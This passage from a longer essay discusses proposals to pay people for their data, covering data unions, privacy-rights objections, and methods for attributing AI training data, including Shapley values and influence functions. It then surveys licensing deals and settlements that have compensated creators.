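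Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, point out that companies have less reason to invest in collecting data if users can sell it to every competitor. Jones and Tonetti don't account for this investment because they treat data as something that consumption produces automatically.

Their model has two platforms competing over two periods. Data collected in the first period improves the service in the second, but it can also give one platform enough of an advantage to raise its prices. Individual users ignore both effects when they decide what to share. Platforms collect too little data if they are evenly matched, but one that is far ahead may collect too much. Privacy laws make no real difference in the model because platforms pass the cost on to users. Forcing platforms to share data weakens the leader but discourages both from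 collecting it. Letting platforms trade data is worse for competition, since the stronger platform buys from the weaker one.

Cong and Mayer's solution is a user union, which they call a data union in the revised version of the paper, *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy*. The union could subsidize members' contributions when platforms have too little data and tax them when platforms have too much. It could also act as a trust that sells everyone's data at a negotiated price. The tax would make members pay to supply data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that supplying data is work and should be paid.

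In Cong and Mayer's model, a union always makes users better off because they define it as knowing what is best for users as a group and doing it. Real unions have officers with interests of their own and members who disagree. The Datavakbond never got as far as a negotiation.

### Privacy as a right

EFF's main objection would apply even if the payments were large. It regards privacy as a right like free speech and argues that pricing it encourages people to give it up when they need money. Grant (2019) makes the same argument for the Consumer Federation of America in *Privacy is a Human Right*. EFF gives the example of AT&T, which planned to take $5 to $10 off phone bills for customers who accepted more targeted ads. Customers who needed the discount would give up privacy that those who could easily do without it would keep.

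The price of data is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. EFF found companies selling lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or about eight cents a person. You might not mind telling someone where you went to high school, but a mortgage lender could use the answer to place you in a group it considers risky. EFF also asks who would set the price. Companies know far more than anyone else about what they earn from data, and a bill in Oregon would have let them decide what health data was worth.

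An experiment supports the worry about poorer people. In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) asked Facebook users the lowest price at which they would sell researchers all their Facebook data, including private messages. A random offer determined whether they sold and for how much, so they had nothing to gain by misstating their price. Answers clustered below $250 and at $10,000 or more. Lower-income participants asked for as little as half of what higher-income participants did. Women and Black participants also asked for less, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and attitudes to privacy.

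Collis and colleagues then told participants either what Facebook earned per North American user or how much compensation some users had received for misuse of their data. About 29% changed their price, and nearly all of them raised it. The differences between groups narrowed but did not disappear. Better information would therefore help, but poor people would probably still be overrepresented among the first to sell.

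EFF compares payment with strong privacy laws, but most Americans don't have those. Poorer users already exchange the same data for free services, so refusing to pay them doesn't protect their privacy. A law could ban the most dangerous uses and allow payment for the rest. EFF would probably still object on moral grounds, however large the payments, because it thinks any price teaches people to see privacy as something to trade.

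Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that giving people control over their data and giving them money for it have the same flaw. Companies collect data mainly to learn about groups, and then apply what they learn to people who never agreed to anything. In her example, a homeowner named Alice installs an Amazon Ring doorbell camera and joins its neighborhood app, knowing the app works with the local police. The camera also affects her neighbors Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Both might benefit from the extra security, but Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence against her.

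Alice has fully consented, and paying her would not help Cara. It could make things worse by giving more people a reason to install cameras. An economist might say that both neighbors bear an externality, but Viljoen argues that this misses the difference between them, because the camera can also reinforce racial inequality. Compensating Cara would not make that acceptable. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data to allow, including valuable ones that a system of individual choices might prevent.

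Like Jonker, she doubts that individual users have any bargaining power. She also thinks they would be hard to organize, because they don't think of themselves as a group and data collection is so painless that it rarely makes anyone angry enough to act.

### What collective bargaining can fix

Most replies to these objections rely on people negotiating as a group. *Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, proposes elected unions that would pool members' data and bargain with platforms over its use. Viljoen herself later helped write the 2026 plan for Data Rights Associations.

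Bargaining works best against the low prices that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. A union can consider what its members' data reveals about one another and get them to hold out together. It can also avoid Gans's result if it negotiates the price of the service along with the payment, since the platform could otherwise take the money back by raising that price. But a union strong enough to control both could demand a cheaper service instead, without anyone having to work out what each person's data was worth.

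A union would answer only part of EFF's objection. A single negotiated rate would stop companies from paying less to people who ask for less, and the union could insist on seeing the companies' figures. But poorer members would still have more reason to vote for money over privacy, and if they won, the members who wanted privacy would lose some of it too. The law would have to stop the union from bargaining away some protections, much as it stops a trade union from agreeing to wages below the legal minimum.

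Viljoen's objection is harder to answer. Cara isn't a Ring customer, so she has no subscription to cancel, and a union of Ring users has no duty to her. Under the 2026 plan, an association she had joined could sue the Ring users' union, but only if it found out about the harm. In any case, public law should decide whether the police have access to the footage.

Collective bargaining also can't raise payments above what companies earn from the data, and even Meta's entire profit, divided among its users, would be very little per person. Larger payments would have to come from uses of data worth much more than advertising, and AI training is the obvious candidate.

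## Paying the people behind AI training data

Lanier applied data dignity to large AI models in "There Is No A.I." (*The New Yorker*, April 20, 2023). He thinks a model is best seen as a collaboration among the people whose text and images trained it. In *Hidden*, the novelist Grunberg quotes him describing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as something like a Wikipedia with much more data, "mashed together using statistics". In UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recorded talk on the essay, Lanier proposes explaining a model's outputs by calculating how much particular inputs influenced them. The most influential contributors would get credit and pay.

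In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, Lanier says the system might not account for the billions of people who have made "ambient" contributions, though it might include more of them over time. This is a much more modest claim than the 2018 estimate of $20,000 for an average family.

Lanier repeated the argument several times in 2026. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that he told the StarTalk podcast that contributors to a language model are less visible than Wikipedia's and contribute far less voluntarily. He also expects problems such as hallucination to become easier to solve once developers pay attention to the people behind the data. The description of the Foresight Institute podcast episode *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative* says that he considers a universal basic income unstable and would prefer a "creativity economy", in which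 people earn money from what they contribute to AI.

AI proofs are a hard case for this view. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. If so, no training document contains it, and there is nobody to pay for supplying it.

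Lanier had given a partial answer in April. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports him saying that AI may well produce new theories, but that these would still rest on the work of real people, whom science traditionally credits through citations. This is reasonable, since mathematicians cite the work they build on even when its authors had no idea of the new result. But a citation doesn't measure how much of a result belongs to the person cited. The proof also depended on computing power and OpenAI's training methods, so calling it a collaboration among the people in the training data leaves out other contributors. Proofs like this one support crediting earlier mathematicians, but they don't show how much to pay them.

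### Dividing the credit

Data attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data influenced a model or one of its outputs. Even perfect estimates could be converted into pay in more than one way.

Suppose writers A and B supply interchangeable texts. Training a model on either text adds 6 to its value, and training it on both adds no more. Writer C supplies a different text that adds 4, so all three together add 10. The obvious way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see how much value the model loses. Removing C's text reduces the value by 4, but removing only A's or only B's changes nothing because the other remains. This method therefore gives A and B nothing and leaves 6 of the 10 unassigned.

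The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by crediting each writer with the value they would add if the writers joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A adds 6 in the half of the orders where A joins before B and nothing in the other half, for an average of 3. B also gets 3, and C always adds 4, so the total is now 10.

This still leaves out the company, without which the texts would train nothing. If we add it to the calculation as a fourth participant, it gets 6 and the writers share 4:

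| Method | A | B | C | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 0 | 0 | 4 | not counted |
| Shapley value, writers only | 3 | 3 | 4 | not counted |
| Shapley value with the company | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, with A and B in one mediator | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

The company does well because it can play A and B off against each other. If they join a mediator of individual data, it can withhold the full 6, and their combined share rises from 2 to 3. But the mediator has to represent everyone with an interchangeable text. If a third such writer stays outside, the company loses nothing when the mediator withholds its members' work.

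People could also game the Shapley value by submitting duplicates. In the version without the company, if A submits the same text under two names, there are three interchangeable texts worth 2 each, and A collects 4 instead of 3. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, suggest giving priority to the oldest source, partly to remove the incentive to make copies.

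Calculating exact Shapley values for a real model is infeasible because even twenty contributors can form more than a million combinations, and each would need its own trained model. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes In-Run Data Shapley, an approximation that needs less computation because it estimates the values as the model trains.

### How well attribution works

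Most research on large models uses influence functions, which estimate what would happen if a developer removed a training text and trained the model again. The influence of a training text *z* on an answer *q* is roughly

∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error on a piece of text, ∇*L* measures how that error changes as the model's internal settings change, and *H* describes the error's curvature. A training text scores highly if learning from it makes the model more likely to produce the answer.

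Since the method estimates the effect of removing one text, it has the same problem with interchangeable texts as the top row of the table. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 documents, and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. For TRAK, a popular method, the share fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. For EK-FAC, a more elaborate method, it fell from 70% to 45%. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, though the invented facts contained distinctive words that made this easier.

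The usual measure of error is part of the problem because it gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. A word the model gives a 99% probability counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the alternative that Yu and colleagues propose. Switching to the alternative and counting only the most relevant words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. This suggests that some of the failures come from the methods and can be fixed, but it doesn't settle how to pay 50 people who all wrote the same thing.

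Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a different problem. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, to see which facts depended on those sentences. For those facts, at most 35% of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest mentioned both halves. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

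These rankings may be less wrong than they look. The Wikipedia model could produce roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported, and only 261 of them depended on the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues removed. It may have picked up the others from scattered mentions or guessed them from related facts. If so, payments that accurately tracked influence could go to thousands of people who mentioned Paris, while the person who wrote that it is France's capital got almost nothing. Most people would probably find that unfair. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to "unfair compensation". They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

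Microsoft has also worked on tracing sources. Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025), a copy of a TechCrunch report, describes a project to train models so that developers can efficiently estimate the influence of particular photos or books. The evidence was a job listing for a research intern, which showed what Microsoft hoped to do but not whether the method worked. Best of AI's summary (2025) of the same report says that Lanier was involved.

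The following year, Lanier co-authored a Microsoft paper on attribution, *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026). The researchers trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked questions about the contents. They built a separate ranking system to find the article behind each answer. It put a correct source in its top ten for 77% of plain questions but only 18% of indirect ones, and for 52% on average across five kinds of question. The best existing search methods averaged 37%. This is progress, but the system searched only a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas commercial models train on trillions of words. Unlike the project in the job listing, it looks for sources that support an answer and doesn't measure what caused the answer. *DataDignity* describes the system as an aid for human auditors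 and warns against using it to assign legal or causal responsibility. A payment system that relied on the top ten would pay all ten sources, including as many as nine wrong ones that an auditor could discard.

Computing requirements are becoming less of an obstacle. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested an influence method on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows the main one. After a preparatory pass through the data, the method needed 1.4 terabytes of storage and 14 minutes to score 1,000 answers. For a billion documents of main training data, it would need about 380 terabytes and two and a half days per 1,000 answers on the same hardware. A large company could afford that for a sample of answers, but not for every answer. The method's accuracy is less impressive. In a test on a small model, its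 scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the measured effects of removing individual examples.

Finding exact matches between a model's answer and its training data is easier. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which, GeekWire reported, highlights phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and links to the sources. The matches are easy to check, but they don't show that the model relied on those sources, and they exclude anything the model has reworded. Finding them also requires access to the training data, which most commercial developers don't disclose.

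### What training data is worth

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped in 2018 that someone would measure how much value data adds to a service. The best-known estimate for language models instead measures what the data would cost to produce. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At this rate, 1,000 words cost about $2.14 and a novel costs $150.

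The wage used in the estimate is deliberately far below a fair one. At that wage, the estimated value of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is about $86,000, although its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. Even so, the estimated cost of the data was at least ten times the cost of training for every model in the study, and 300 times for GPT-4. The estimates for several datasets exceeded $10 billion.

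These figures show how much work went into the data, but they are a poor guide to what companies would pay for it. People wrote most of this text for other reasons and would have written it anyway. Replacement cost does limit the price, because a company won't pay more for a text than it would cost to commission an equally good one. If a replacement for A and B's text costs 2, their mediator can't get more than 2 for it, even though the text adds 6 to the model's value. If $10 billion were shared equally among a billion writers, each would get $10.

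### Who has been paid

The payments so far have had little to do with influence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. Authors and publishers share about $3,000 per book, before legal fees, for roughly 500,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The money therefore compensates for past infringement and doesn't license any future training. The payment per book is the same however much the book influenced the model, so the price reflects Anthropic's legal risk more than the value of the books.

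Licensing deals pay for access and use, and most of the money goes to organizations. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 deals that publishers and platforms made without the consent of the people who created the material. For example, Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts, which Reddit's users write for free. HarperCollins treated its authors better that year by asking them to opt in to a three-year license for AI training and offering $5,000 a book, half of it for the author.

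Denmark's press organization, DPCMO, represents 99% of the country's news industry and has made a collective licensing deal with ProRata, whose search engine answers questions using news articles. ProRata advertises that it shares 50% of revenue with content partners, though the terms of the Danish deal are not public. The engine retrieves articles when someone asks a question, so ProRata can identify which ones it used without tracing the answer back through a model's training. DPCMO works much like a mediator of individual data (MID), but its members are publishers, and Wührl and colleagues note that the deal may not reflect the interests of individual journalists.

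Some websites have started charging for crawling, the automated copying of pages that supplies much of the data used to train AI. In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets owners set a price for each page a crawler requests. The owner receives the same amount whether or not the page is used to train a model.

| Payment | Who receives it | What it pays for |
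|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Authors and publishers | Past infringement |
| HarperCollins license | Author and publisher, half each | Use in training |
| Google's deal with Reddit | Reddit | Access to users' posts |
| ProRata's deal with DPCMO | News publishers | Use in answers |
| Cloudflare's crawl charges | Website owners | Access |

### Objections and replies

Most people would get very little. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when it made the Google deal, so sharing all the money among them would have paid each about 82 cents a year. Future payments could be larger, but they would be split among a great many contributors. A 10% royalty on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would pay each of a billion people $10 a year.

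Lanier's plan to start with the most influential contributors is a good answer to this, since the same royalty would pay a million people $10,000 each. But it depends on identifying those people, which current attribution methods can't do reliably. Not everyone wants money, either. Wührl and colleagues point out that many academics might let AI systems use their papers for free if the systems cited them, and citing a paper doesn't require calculating its share.

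A more basic objection is that nobody owes anything for learning from public material. Kandpal and Raffel give the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's software faster and gets a raise. She doesn't owe the blogger any of the raise. The usual reply is that a model learns from far more work than any person could, and can then compete with the people who produced it. I expect people to find this reply more convincing for novelists and reporters, whose work a model might replace, than for someone who once posted a restaurant review.

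Required payments could also strengthen the largest AI companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared data costs with revenue at ten developers. Even at a wage of $3.85 an hour, the data would have cost eight of them more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it. They suggest a royalty, which lets a small developer pay little until its model makes money. A royalty works less well for developers who give their models away, because other companies could profit from a free model without owing anything. Small developers can also train on public-domain and openly licensed text, which now totals trillions of words.

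Royalties don't stop publishers and platforms from keeping the money. HarperCollins asked its authors for permission and split the fee with them, but it did so by choice. Authors backed by a guild may be able to demand similar terms. Reddit's users have no contract to renegotiate and would need a mediator of their own.

AI companies may also stop needing the contributors, because they can train on synthetic data generated by other models. Wührl and colleagues accept that this might defeat efforts to support creators through attribution. They reply that readers value sources they know and trust, that facts and language keep changing, and that synthetic data ultimately comes from the people whose work trained the model that generated it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) also warns that synthetic datasets may contain proprietary material from the original training data. Wührl and colleagues want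 the duty to credit and pay people to cover synthetic data too, because companies could otherwise avoid this duty for any text by running it through a model first.

That is a good argument for a legal duty, but it gives contributors no bargaining power. Once a company has a model that can generate substitutes for their work, contributors have nothing left to withhold. Reporters are in a stronger position because no model can generate news of future events from past reporting.

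Companies can also hire experts to write examples and correct a model's answers. This is the closest thing yet to the "data jobs" that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues predicted, in which people earn wages for supplying data on purpose. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for labeling and similar data work. But the wages go only to the people a company hires, not to those whose earlier writing made the model good enough to need experts. Workers paid only by the hour also have no claim on later revenue from the model, which is the part of the proceeds Lanier most wanted people to share.
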